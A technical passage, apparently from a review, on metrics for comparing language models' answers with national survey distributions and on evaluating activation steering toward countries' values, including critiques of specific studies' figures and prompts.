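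The square root of this number is the Jensen–Shannon distance, here 0.604. Both the divergence and the distance are abbreviated "JSD". The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a Python library, returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. A paper can therefore report the same pair of distributions as 0.37, 0.60, 0.25 or 0.50, depending on the measure and the base of the logarithm. Liu and colleagues specify that their "JSD" is the divergence, but they don't give the base.

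The choice between divergence and distance matters for judging steering. The distance is the square root of the divergence, so a vector that cuts the divergence by 75% cuts the distance by only 50%. Two models can also rank differently on average divergence than on average distance. If one model has divergences of 0 and 0.36 on two questions and another has 0.16 on both, the second has the lower average divergence (0.16 against 0.18) but the higher average distance (0.4 against 0.3). Readers cannot convert a published average of one measure into an average of the other, because the average of the square roots is generally not the square root of the average.

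### Wasserstein distance

A second model has shares (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). It puts 70% on "not at all important", while 70% of people say family is very important. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers is 0.365 bits, the same as for the model that favored "rather important", because the measure treats the options as unrelated labels.

Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It uses cumulative shares, where F(k) is the share of answers on option k or any earlier one, and sums the gaps over a scale with K options:

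W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k = 1 to K − 1

The human cumulative shares are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The model that favors "rather important" has cumulative shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so its distance is 0.6, because moving 60% of its answers by one step would make the two distributions equal. The other model has cumulative shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its distance is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, because 60% of its answers would have to move three steps.

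Scales differ in length, so researchers usually divide the distance by K − 1, the largest possible distance on a K-point scale. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the result from 1 and average over questions to get an alignment score. Liu and colleagues use the same score for the World Values Survey. The two models above score 0.8 and 0.4. Papers do not always show the division. The formula in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* omits it, so the paper's average distance of about 0.21 could mean a fifth of one step or a fifth of the whole scale.

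Wasserstein distance assumes that adjacent answers are equally far apart, but "very important" may not be as far from "rather important" as "rather important" is from "not very important". "Don't know" also has no position on the scale, and the measure is unsuitable for unordered options such as a list of national priorities. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses total variation instead for the 18 of its 193 questions that have unordered options.

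### Averages, map positions and correlations

Many papers compare only the average answers. With μ for an average, the normalized error of the mean is

|μ_P − μ_Q| / (K − 1)

The error of the mean, counted in steps, is never larger than the Wasserstein distance, but it can be much smaller. If half of the people answer 1 and half answer 4, the human distribution is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). A model distribution of (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) has the same mean, 2.5, so the error of the mean is zero even though no person gave either of the model's answers. The Wasserstein distance is 1.0, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit, its maximum.

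Distance on the cultural map inherits this blindness. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

The two coordinates summarize ten averages, so different errors can cancel. A model that overstates the importance of God and understates national pride can still have the right score on the traditional to secular-rational axis. The distance also combines the two axes, so when evaluating steering it helps to add a gap-closure ratio for the targeted axis and an entanglement ratio for movement on the other.

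The length of a map unit depends on how the researchers built the map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* applies a similar method to individual people's answers instead of national averages, and then rescales the two components:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

One unit of the first component counts for about 12% more distance than one unit of the second. In this construction, the two components explain 39% of the variation. This is lower than the 71% that *Measuring the Machine* gives because individual answers also vary within countries.

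Correlation across items answers a different question: are the model's averages high where the human averages are high? With hᵢ for the human average on question i and mᵢ for the model's,

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

If a model's answer to every question is exactly one scale point higher than a country's average, the correlation between the two sets of answers is still a perfect 1. Correlation is therefore a poor test of whether a model's answers match a country's, though it can show whether they follow the same pattern across questions.

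Two baselines in *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with human survey answers under 12 promotional conditions, show why one measure is not enough. The first puts all probability on the human average in each condition, so it has no error in the mean and a correlation of 1.0, but none of the human spread. The second gives the pooled human distribution every time, so it matches the overall spread but has zero correlation with the changes between conditions. Reporting several measures together guards against both failures. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports Kullback–Leibler divergence, Wasserstein distance, means, standard deviations and a rank correlation for the same ratings.

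### Flat answers and concentrated answers

Suppose the human shares for options 1 to 4 are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One model picks at random, so each option gets 25%. Another always gives option 1, the most common human answer. A third always gives option 2, which happens to equal the human average of 2.0.

| Model's answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Wasserstein distance (steps) | Error of the mean (steps) |
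|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always option 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always option 2 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each of the three measures ranks the three models in a different order. Both measures that compare whole distributions score the model with no information above the one that correctly identifies the most common answer, because the uninformed model's answers are closer to the human spread. Anything that flattens a model's answers can therefore improve its score without adding any knowledge of the country.

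Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to reduce the distance between model and human answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested two methods at five temperatures. One prompts Phi-3 Mini to answer as a member of a demographic group. The other, OpinionGPT, is a set of versions of Phi-3 Mini fine-tuned on posts from such groups. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the average distance from 0.235 to 0.213 for prompting and from 0.223 to 0.192 for OpinionGPT. At 0.9, the temperature used for the study's main results, the two methods differed by 0.021, which is about as much as the higher temperature reduced the distance for prompting. Prompting at 1.0 also had a slightly smaller distance than OpinionGPT at 0.7 (0.213 against 0.214).

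A steering vector could produce the same kind of improvement. If strong steering makes a model less certain about everything, its option-token probabilities flatten and its Wasserstein distance may fall for most countries at once. A fair comparison would first adjust the unsteered model's temperature until its answers are as spread out as the steered model's, then compare their distances.

Averaging over option orders is a sensible remedy for position bias, but it can also flatten the answers. If a model always chooses the letter A, whatever it stands for, averaging over all orders gives every option an equal share. In the example above, that model would score better than the one that identifies the most common answer.

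Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and averaged the results over the order of the answer options. The base models (those not trained to follow instructions) gave nearly uniform answers. On average across questions, models' answers were no closer to those of the US population, or of any state's population, than to a uniform distribution. The population groups that a model matched best were those whose own answers were closest to uniform, and the same pattern held for opinion surveys from earlier work.

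The census questions are an odd test of values because they ask about things like the respondent's sex and health insurance, and a model with no person to describe has no right answer. The models are also old, and instruction training did tend to bring answers closer to the census among those above 70 billion parameters. The point about ranking still holds, and it is consistent with OLMo's misleadingly close match with Mongolia.

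Concentrated answers create the opposite problem. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered 100 times for each of 63 demographic profiles from China, Slovakia and the United States. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the Polish model Bielik chose 5 in 90% of its runs. Of the real men in that group, 37% chose 10. The normalized Wasserstein distance between Bielik's answers and the men's was 0.365.

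Czolgowski and Iyasele also report that Google's Gemma concentrated on 7 for nearly all profiles, whatever the country, and that Alibaba's Qwen concentrated on 7 and 8. The claim about Gemma does not fit the distances they report. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that kept answering 7 would be at least 4.2 steps away, or 0.47 after dividing by 9. They list 0.199 for Gemma on the Chinese profiles, so either Gemma answered far lower than 7 for many of them or the distance is wrong. Qwen's distance of 0.436 is consistent with the answers they describe.

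Their study covers a single question, but it shows how much the distribution of a country's answers affects the score. In China, 52% of respondents chose 1. A model that always answered 1 would have a distance of about (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.20 from the Chinese distribution, as good as Gemma's result. American answers cluster at both ends of the scale, with 39% at 10, so a model that always gave the same answer could not achieve a low distance. Gemma and Bielik both had lower distances for China than for the United States, and Czolgowski and Iyasele rightly do not interpret this as an affinity with Chinese values.

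A model's answers can also be about right on average but vary too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared 11 models with people in operations management experiments. In one experiment, the gap between model and human answers came more from the models' answers being too concentrated than from a wrong average, so a score based on averages would have missed most of it.

### How far the measures agree in practice

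Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which measure they used. For each of eight models, they calculated the correlations among the alignment score, a normalized mean absolute error and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. This suggests that a model that matches a country well under one measure will usually match it well under another.

A correlation of 0.86 is only partly reassuring for steering, because it leaves about a quarter of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. That is enough to reverse a comparison between two methods with similar results. Liu and colleagues also used percentages that the models stated, which tend to be spread out like human answers. The measures in the table above disagree most over concentrated answers, which are typical of option-token probabilities, so agreement could well be lower for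 those probabilities.

### How answers go together

All of these measures compare answers one question at a time. If half of a country's people find abortion justifiable and half find homosexuality justifiable, these may be the same people, which splits the country into two camps. The two opinions may also be unrelated, so that a quarter of the population holds each of the four combinations. A model can match the share of people giving each answer to both questions, with a distance of zero, and still misrepresent how the two opinions are related.

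*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested this with the same two methods, prompting and OpinionGPT, for ten groups: Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, men, women, two age groups, liberals and conservatives. Every version of the model answered each of 193 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey 500 times. The researchers set aside questions whose answers have no natural order and averaged each group's answers to the rest. They then calculated how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups, did the same for the human data, and compared the two sets of correlations.

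They also worked out what low and high scores to expect. For the low end, they shuffled the human group averages separately for each question, which destroys any link between questions. For the high end, they randomly split the human respondents into two halves and compared the halves.

| | Match in pattern, question pairs | Typical error, question pairs | Match in pattern, topic pairs | Typical error, topic pairs |
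|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The match in pattern is the correlation between the model's and the humans' lists of correlations, and the typical error is the root mean square difference between them. On question pairs, OpinionGPT and prompting both did better than shuffled data but fell far short of the agreement between two halves of the human sample. When the researchers scored each question separately, OpinionGPT was closer than prompting to the human answers for most groups. But it did worse than prompting on the pattern, and when the researchers grouped the questions into 12 topics, it no longer matched the human pattern.

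The correlations rest on ten groups, some of which overlap, and a different ten might have produced quite different results. Correlations between groups can also be absent among individuals. The two halves of the human data agree almost perfectly because each average covers a large number of respondents. The study also used one small model. Still, the gap between 0.158 and 0.999 is too large for these limitations to explain.

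If researchers steer with one activation vector and vary only α from country to country, all answers move along a single line. Average answers to different questions should then be almost perfectly correlated across the steered countries, far more than across real ones. Country prompts could weaken that correlation. Within one country, by contrast, answers to different questions are independent when the model gets each question in a separate run, so no simulated Vietnamese respondent has a consistent set of views. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* suggests instead letting each answer depend on the earlier ones, which would produce complete questionnaires to compare with real ones.

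A model can also score well on separate questions and still predict individual people's answers poorly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models asked for a whole distribution of answers came within a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023 of the human answers to the US General Social Survey. When asked to predict individual respondents' answers, models at best tied with simple statistical baselines and usually did worse. Even a perfect model would get some individuals wrong, so *Survey Response Generation* compares its individual-level scores with two reference points. The lower one comes from randomly shuffled human answers, and the upper one comes from a conventional statistical model trained on the survey itself.

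### Reference points for a score

Scores for whole distributions need similar reference points, because a model can get a high alignment score without being told which country to match. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 0.88 for Germany and 0.83 for China when the prompt named no country.

Sampling error in the human survey limits how small the expected distance can be. If the human shares from the earlier example (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) are the true population shares, a survey with an effective sample of 1,200 people will still differ from them slightly, so even a perfect model would have an expected Wasserstein distance of about 0.03 steps from the survey result. With 15 respondents, it would be about a quarter of a step. This is why scores for narrow demographic groups are unstable. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled their human respondents and found that the 95% confidence interval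 for the normalized distance was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people, but less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300.

The model's answers also have sampling error. Five answers drawn from exactly the right distribution would be 0.46 steps away from it on average, barely less than the 0.5 for equal shares. With five answers per question, as in Kambhatla and colleagues' evaluation, only averaging over many questions can reduce the random error, and the average will still overstate the distance.

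Equal shares are the natural reference point for a model with no information. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this into the score of a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where U gives every option the same share. A perfect match scores 100 and equal shares score 0. In the example above, always choosing the correct most common option scores −200, because its total variation distance is 0.6 and that of equal shares is 0.2. (For the benchmark itself, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when the human answers are themselves evenly spread.) The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten scored below zero, including a three-billion-parameter Qwen model at −12.04. Newer large models may do much better, but steering researchers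 often work with models of about that small size, and for those it is a real question whether a steered model beats equal shares at all.

Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one, using the same prompt and the same way of collecting answers, shows what the vector itself contributed. The evaluation also needs a baseline that gives every answer option an equal share, because a vector can halve a model's distance from the human answers and still leave it farther from them than that baseline.

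The hardest test is to compare a steered model's answers with those of countries other than its target. If a model steered toward Vietnam ends up equally close to Thailand and Indonesia, the vector has moved it toward a region, or toward the middle of the world's answers. Liu and colleagues compared eight models, before any steering, with the average human distribution over all countries. Three of them (Aya-23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) were no closer to any country than that average was. DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same score for each of the six countries it matched best, although those countries differ from one another, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it had captured an average view with little sensitivity to any one country. A steered model should at least be closer to its target country than the world average is. If it is also closer than the real answers of a neighboring country,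 the match is hard to explain by flattening or by a general shift.

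## How far steering moves a model toward a country

The simplest measure of success on the cultural map is distance reduction, which is the model's distance from the target country before steering minus its distance afterwards. The gap-closure ratio looks at one axis at a time:

ρ = (steered − base) / (human − base)

Here "base" is the unsteered model's coordinate on that axis, "steered" is its coordinate after steering, and "human" is the country's coordinate. At ρ = 0 the model has not moved along the axis, and at ρ = 1 it matches the country's coordinate. A ratio above 1 means the model overshot the country, and a negative ratio means it moved away from the country.

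Suppose the unsteered model sits at (2.0, 1.5), the country at (−1.0, 0.5) and the steered model at (0.5, −0.5). On the first axis, ρ is (0.5 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.5, so steering closed half the gap. On the second, ρ is (−0.5 − 1.5) / (0.5 − 1.5) = 2.0, because steering moved the model down two units when the country was only one unit below. The model's distance from the country fell from √(3.0² + 1.0²) = 3.16 to √(1.5² + 1.0²) = 1.80, a reduction of 43%.

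All of that improvement came from the first axis. On the second, the model started one unit above the country and finished one unit below it, so it got no closer. The share of the gap that remains on an axis is |1 − ρ|, so steering helps only when ρ is between 0 and 2. Averaging the two ratios gives 1.25, which is misleading because it looks like a slight overshoot and describes neither axis.

The ratio is also unstable when the starting gap is small. If the model begins 0.1 units from the country on one axis, a drift of 0.3 units produces a ρ of 3 or −3, although the movement hardly matters on the map. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, avoid this by measuring along the straight line from start to target. They developed the method for models that rewrite text to a requested length or reading level, but the geometry is the same. In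 the example, the model covered 65% of the line's length, and its sideways movement was 57% as long as its overall movement. These figures don't show which value the model overshot, so ρ is still useful for evaluating a country.

### The dilemmas and how well they stand in for the survey

Dang and colleagues used both measures in June 2026 to evaluate three small models (Qwen, Gemma and Llama) and four target countries (India, Vietnam, Mexico and Denmark). In an earlier version from May, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Dang and Masud (2026) steered the same models at strengths that were fixed across countries, 0.2 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.4 for Llama. The June version also tuned the strength to each country, combined the vector with a country prompt, tested for significance, and checked the dilemmas against human respondents.

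The 600 dilemmas consist of 20 for each combination of the ten map items and three settings: family, workplace and law. Two people and the model Claude Opus 4.7 rated the 300 test dilemmas on whether each fitted its survey topic, avoided presenting one answer as morally better, and could happen in daily life. At least two of the three raters passed 296 dilemmas, and all three passed 239. But they rarely objected to the same ones, and their agreement after correction for chance was close to zero. One person considered 15 dilemmas non-neutral, the other none, and Claude 25. Dang and colleagues correctly point out that this correction is unreliable when nearly everything passes, but the pass rate still depends heavily on who does the rating.

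The check with human respondents is more informative. Sixty-five Vietnamese participants answered the ten survey items and then 30 of the dilemmas, three per item. Dang and colleagues used a regression and a rank correlation to test whether each person's survey answer predicted their choices in the matching dilemmas. The relationship was statistically significant on at least one test for six of the ten items.

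| Survey item | Rank correlation (adjusted p) | Regression (adjusted p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | | |
| Importance of God | 0.65 (<0.001) | 0.836 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 (<0.001) | 0.897 |
| Qualities for children | 0.41 (0.002) | 0.633 |
| National pride | 0.12 (0.436) | 0.633 |
| Abortion | 0.07 (0.580) | 0.001 |
| **Survival to self-expression** | | |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 (<0.001) | <0.001 |
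| Happiness | 0.20 (0.191) | 0.632 |
| Signing a petition | 0.13 (0.436) | 0.534 |
| Security or self-expression | −0.11 (0.436) | 0.838 |
| Trust | −0.30 (0.034) | 0.534 |

Trust counts as one of the six, but its correlation is negative. People who said in the survey that others can be trusted were apparently less likely to choose the trusting option in the dilemmas. Excluding trust, the study supports four of the five items on the traditional to secular-rational axis and only one, homosexuality, on the other axis.

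The two tests also disagree more than one would expect, and homosexuality is the only item that passed both. The correlation of 0.65 for the importance of God should normally show up in the regression too, but it did not. The count used in the correlation may explain this. If it records how often a person's choices matched their own survey answer, it will correlate with that answer even when everyone picks the same option.

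With 65 people and three dilemmas per item, a failed test is weak evidence against an item. Happiness would be especially hard to confirm in Vietnam, because almost everyone there reports being happy. Dang and colleagues also suggest that some items failed because their dilemmas measure something broader than the survey question. The happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, and the national pride dilemmas set nationalism against cosmopolitanism. A model can therefore match Vietnam's happiness score by choosing happiness over duty at the right rate, although the Vietnamese respondents were reporting how happy they were.

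### The country prompts

Dang and colleagues wrote two prompts for each country. The short one tells the model that it is a person who was born in the country and lives there. The detailed one adds a name, such as Minh for Vietnam or Aarav for India, and an answer to each of the ten map items. Minh, for example, finds God "Moderately important", would never sign a petition and is very proud of being Vietnamese. For each answer, Dang and Masud took the country's average on the item and copied the wording of the closest answer option from the survey's codebook.

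The prompt describes Minh as "Not very happy", which seems to be a mistake. In the survey's Vietnamese sample of 1,200 people, 47.9% said they were very happy, 49.4% said quite happy, and only 2.7% gave either of the two unhappy answers (World Database of Happiness, *European/World Values Survey*, 2021). A reversed scale would explain the mistake. The average answer is 3.45 on a scale where 4 means very happy, which rounds to 3. On that scale 3 means "quite happy", but it means "not very happy" on a scale from 1 for very happy to 4 for not at all happy.

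The Danish prompt has the same problem. Its invented Dane, Soren, is also "Not very happy", although the World Database of Happiness puts fewer than 10% of Danes in the two unhappy categories. Mateo, the invented Mexican, is "Not at all happy", which the same reversal would produce for any country with an average above 3.5. The prompts alone don't show whether the reversal also affected the map coordinates.

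### Vectors, strengths and the direction of the push

Dang and colleagues tested the prompts alone, the general value vector alone, and two combinations. The general vector contains no information about the country. Hybrid 1 adds it to a model that has the detailed country prompt. Hybrid 2 uses the same prompt but adds a vector computed while the country prompt was in place, so this vector can carry some information about the country.

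With the vector alone, they varied α from −0.3 to 0.6 and traced each model's path across the map. The paths levelled off at around 0.5 to 0.6, as expected with forced choices once the model is nearly certain in most dilemmas. The vector therefore can't move a model to a country beyond the end of its path at any strength.

The direction of the shift is harder to explain. Dang and Masud define the vector as activations for the self-expression answer minus activations for the survival answer, so a positive α should move a model toward self-expression. But at α = 0.2, the vector moved Llama 0.17 to 0.26 units toward survival values in every setting. In the legal dilemmas, it moved Gemma about 1.0 unit toward survival values and 2.3 toward traditional ones. Qwen moved slightly toward self-expression at work and slightly toward survival in legal matters, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out.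 A flipped sign in the code or the description would explain why Llama and Gemma moved toward survival values.

Whatever the cause, the direction matters for judging the country results. The unsteered models lean toward secular and self-expressive answers, and India, Mexico and Vietnam are all more traditional and survival-oriented than the models, so a general push in that direction brings a model closer to all three countries at once. In the combined runs, Dang and colleagues tried only positive values of α, reasoning that the prompt already points the model toward the country. For Llama under Hybrid 1, they arrived at the same α, 0.54, for all three countries, so any difference between its results for them came from the prompt.

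### Distances by model and country

These are the distances from each country in map units, where lower is closer:

| Model | Country | Unsteered | Detailed prompt alone | Hybrid 1 | Reduction under Hybrid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 | 77% |
| | India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 | 82% |
| | Mexico | 3.81 | 3.48 | 0.59 | 85% |
| | Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 | 90% |
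| Gemma | Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 | 24% (not significant) |
| | India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 | 80% |
| | Mexico | 3.90 | 3.02 | 1.60 | 59% |
| | Vietnam | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 45% |
| Llama | Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 | 24% |
| | India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 | 24% |
| | Mexico | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 23% |
| | Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 37% |

The detailed prompt alone barely moved Qwen toward Denmark or Vietnam, but adding the vector brought it within 0.63 units of all four countries. Llama moved much less. It also started closer to every country than the other two models did, so a small reduction in distance doesn't necessarily mean it finished far away. Under Hybrid 1, Llama ended up nearer to Vietnam than Gemma did (1.14 against 1.67), even though its distance fell by a smaller percentage.

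For Gemma, the detailed prompt alone beat Hybrid 1 on Denmark and Vietnam. Good tuning should have prevented this, because the search range included α = 0, where Hybrid 1 is just the detailed prompt. The tuning instead chose an α of 0.06 for Denmark and 0.12 for Vietnam, which left Gemma 0.44 and 0.49 units farther from those countries on the test dilemmas than the prompt alone did. Either the 120 tuning dilemmas were misleading, or the vector changed too much when the researchers rebuilt it from all 300. Hybrid 2 did better on Vietnam, with a distance of 0.96, but worse on Denmark, where an α of 0.54 left Gemma at 2.09, almost as far away as it started.

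Under Hybrid 1, Gemma moved away from the Danes on the survival to self-expression axis, with a gap-closure ratio (ρ) between −0.40 and −0.17 in all three settings. It moved toward them on the other axis, where ρ was between 0.22 and 0.54. The overall distance could still fall because most of the original gap must have been on the other axis.

A good overall position can hide errors in particular settings, because averaging lets an overshoot in one setting offset a shortfall in another. In the legal dilemmas, Qwen overshot Vietnam on both axes, with ratios of 1.10 and 1.15, and it also overshot Mexico. It moved less in the workplace dilemmas. Llama never closed more than 53% of a gap in any setting. On the traditional to secular-rational axis for Denmark, it closed 48% in family dilemmas and 2% in legal ones.

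### What the significance test covers

The resampling of test dilemmas that gave Dang and colleagues their confidence intervals also gave them a significance test. They made 10,000 random draws and recalculated the model's position for each one, with and without steering. Each draw gives a difference

Δ = distance without steering − distance with steering

and the p-value is roughly the share of draws in which Δ is zero or less. Using the same draw for both conditions is a good choice, because an unusually easy set of dilemmas then affects both. They also corrected for running 12 tests per country by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on.

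Both hybrids passed for every model and country except Gemma on Denmark. The short prompt passed in one of 12 cases. The average reduction was 2.67 units for Qwen on Vietnam (95% interval 2.33 to 2.99) and 0.59 for Llama on India (0.35 to 0.84). For Gemma on Denmark it was 0.50 (0.05 to 0.96). That interval excludes zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.089.

So the reductions would very probably hold up on another 300 dilemmas of the same kind. But every test compares a method with the unsteered, unprompted model. A significant result for Hybrid 1 therefore shows that the prompt and vector together had an effect, but not how much the vector added. Subtracting the columns of the table gives an estimate of the vector's contribution. Adding it brought Qwen 1.55 to 2.89 units closer than the detailed prompt alone, and Llama 0.34 to 0.71 units closer. The vector helped in ten of the 12 cases,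 but the smaller gains for Llama remain uncertain without a direct test.

Resampling dilemmas also cannot show whether the method works for countries other than these four, and it leaves out uncertainty about the country's own position on the map. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four prompted models with 40 countries on the same ten items. They resampled the survey respondents 2,000 times and recalculated each country's position, so their intervals reflect who happened to take part in the survey. This uncertainty matters little for a gain of 2.67 units, but more for a claim that Qwen at 0.21 units (Hybrid 2) is closer to Vietnam than Qwen at 0.30 (Hybrid 1). Random error also inflates measured distances, so 0.30 may already be about as close as 300 dilemmas can establish.

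### How much of the target the method received in advance

Tuning the steering strength α to a country almost guarantees some improvement, at least on the dilemmas used for tuning. Suppose the model starts 3 units from the country, moves in a straight line as α rises, and stops at the closest point. Even if its direction is off by 45 degrees, it comes within 3 × sin 45° = 2.1 units of the country, a reduction of 29%. Llama's reductions for Denmark, India and Mexico were smaller than this. A fairly small reduction after tuning is therefore poor evidence that the steering vector points toward the country.

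That does not adequately explain Qwen's results. Qwen started 2.97 units from one country and came within 0.30 units of it, which requires a straight path to point within about six degrees of the country. It came nearly as close to the other three. A single number per country cannot set both the direction and the length of the movement, so something else set the direction.

The detailed prompt is the likely explanation, since it contains the target country's answers to the ten items that determine its position. Qwen could have produced the result without having learned anything about Vietnam, by choosing answers that matched Minh's description. The vector apparently made it follow that description much more closely than it did without steering. This effect on instruction-following is interesting and possibly useful, but it is little evidence of what the model had learned about Vietnam.

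Qwen landed very close to Vietnam on the map after reading that Minh is "Not very happy", even though 97% of respondents in Vietnam say they are happy. If Qwen followed the description on this item, it probably got happiness wrong, and errors on other items offset that error. If it didn't, it matched Vietnam for some reason other than the prompt's content. The map position would look the same in both cases, but publishing the steered model's ten averages next to Vietnam's would show which happened.

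A model could match all ten of Vietnam's averages without matching how opinion is spread within the country. For example, it can reach the happiness average of 3.45 by assigning 82% probability to the happier option in every dilemma, which doesn't resemble a population in which about half of people are quite happy and half are very happy.

Dang and colleagues kept the building, tuning and test dilemmas separate, which rules out the possibility that the vector merely encodes the wording of particular dilemmas. It can't rule out more than that, because the same language model drafted the test dilemmas, about the same ten topics and in the same three settings.

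### Testing on other questions and other countries

A harder test would score the steered model on survey questions not used to build the vector, write the prompt or choose α. Dang and colleagues could run a small version with their existing material by leaving out one item, such as abortion, building the vector and prompt from the other nine, and checking whether the model's answers on abortion also move to the country's average. They should move if the vector represents secular values in general, but not if it represents only nine separate topics.

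Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used this kind of design for prompts. They turned individual survey respondents' answers to the map items into short descriptions, had models answer as those people, and scored the combined answers on 35 other World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Sweden, Japan, Ghana and Jordan, lie at the outer edge of the map, where a generally Western set of answers does worst. They scored averages and spread separately. The descriptions improved the averages in most cases, but the models' answers still varied much less than human ones.

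Some of those 35 questions are closely related to the map items, such as those on the importance of religion, divorce, and joining boycotts. A model given someone's view of God can often guess how important religion is to them, so success on that question shows less than success on confidence in the police or whether incomes should be more equal. Ideally, a steering study using this design would report results for closely and distantly related questions separately.

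The prompt lacks a control in which the description and the target country don't match. Researchers could give Qwen the Mexican description with the strength tuned for Vietnam, and measure how close it comes to Vietnam. If it comes almost as close as it does with Minh's description, the result reflects a general shift toward traditional values. Four countries give only 16 combinations of description and target, so the experiment would take little compute. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) includes this type of control in its work on steering toward individual people. The researchers compute a vector from one person's survey answers and test it on that person's other answers, then repeat the test with someone else's profile. On the World Values Survey, profiles without steering predicted unseen answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately when they belonged to the right person. The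 test respondents were not used in training, although all of them live in the United States or the United Kingdom.

For countries, the equivalent would be to predict the steering strength α instead of tuning it. Researchers could find the best strength for 30 countries, work out how it depends on a country's position on the map, and apply that rule to ten countries they had set aside. They would still use the survey to locate the ten countries, but they would no longer choose the strength that gives each one its best score. Daryani and colleagues have already calculated target positions for 40 countries from the survey's public data.

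Testing whether the model itself knows the country also requires removing the detailed description and leaving only the country's name. Dang and colleagues report results for this short prompt without a vector. It hardly moved any of the three models, and it took Llama slightly farther from India, Mexico and Vietnam. Combining the country's name with a vector, and scoring the model on questions outside the ten, would come much closer to testing its knowledge of the country. Research on factual questions gives some reason for optimism. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering vectors that carried over to other languages and other culturally relevant tasks.

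## Steering compared with prompting and other methods

Steering requires access to a model's internals and a search for a layer and strength that work, whereas prompting can be as simple as typing a country's name. A steering result is therefore hard to judge without knowing how closely the same model matches the country's survey answers when given a good prompt.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same information about the target, the same tuning effort and the same test questions. Dang and colleagues used the same description of each country in the detailed prompt and Hybrid 1, and tested both on the same dilemmas. But the tuning was uneven, because they chose α separately for each country and used one fixed wording of the prompt. They could have evened it out by trying a dozen wordings on the 120 tuning dilemmas and keeping the best one for each country. This might have made a large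 difference, since optimizing the prompts with software cut the models' error by about two-thirds in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

It is harder to give the methods equal information. A network trained on thousands of people's survey answers can put more information into a vector than fits in a prompt, while a vector for secular values in general contains nothing specific to Vietnam. At a minimum, a study should state what information each method received.

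### Twenty countries' answers to crash dilemmas

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* tests activation steering and several alternatives on one model and one set of questions. The human data come from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The groups differ in one of six attributes: species, gender, age, fitness, social status or number of lives. The model answered 310 of these dilemmas for each of 20 countries, in the country's language.

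For each attribute, the researchers average the model's probability of sparing one side, such as the young. They compare the six averages with the human ones by straight-line distance:

misalignment = √(Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²), for k = 1 to 6

where mₖ is the model's average on attribute k and hₖ is the human average, both between 0 and 1. A model that is off by 0.2 on every attribute has a misalignment of 0.49. These are the results for Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters:

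| Method | What it uses | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The dilemma in the country's language | 0.454 |
| Survey-profile prompt | One paragraph on the country's average values | 0.452 |
| Fixed shift | One constant per country, added to the option scores | 0.439 |
| Activation steering | One vector per country | 0.430 |
| Random dropout | Nothing about the country | 0.403 |
| Persona ensemble | Average over six descriptions of people from the country | 0.364 |
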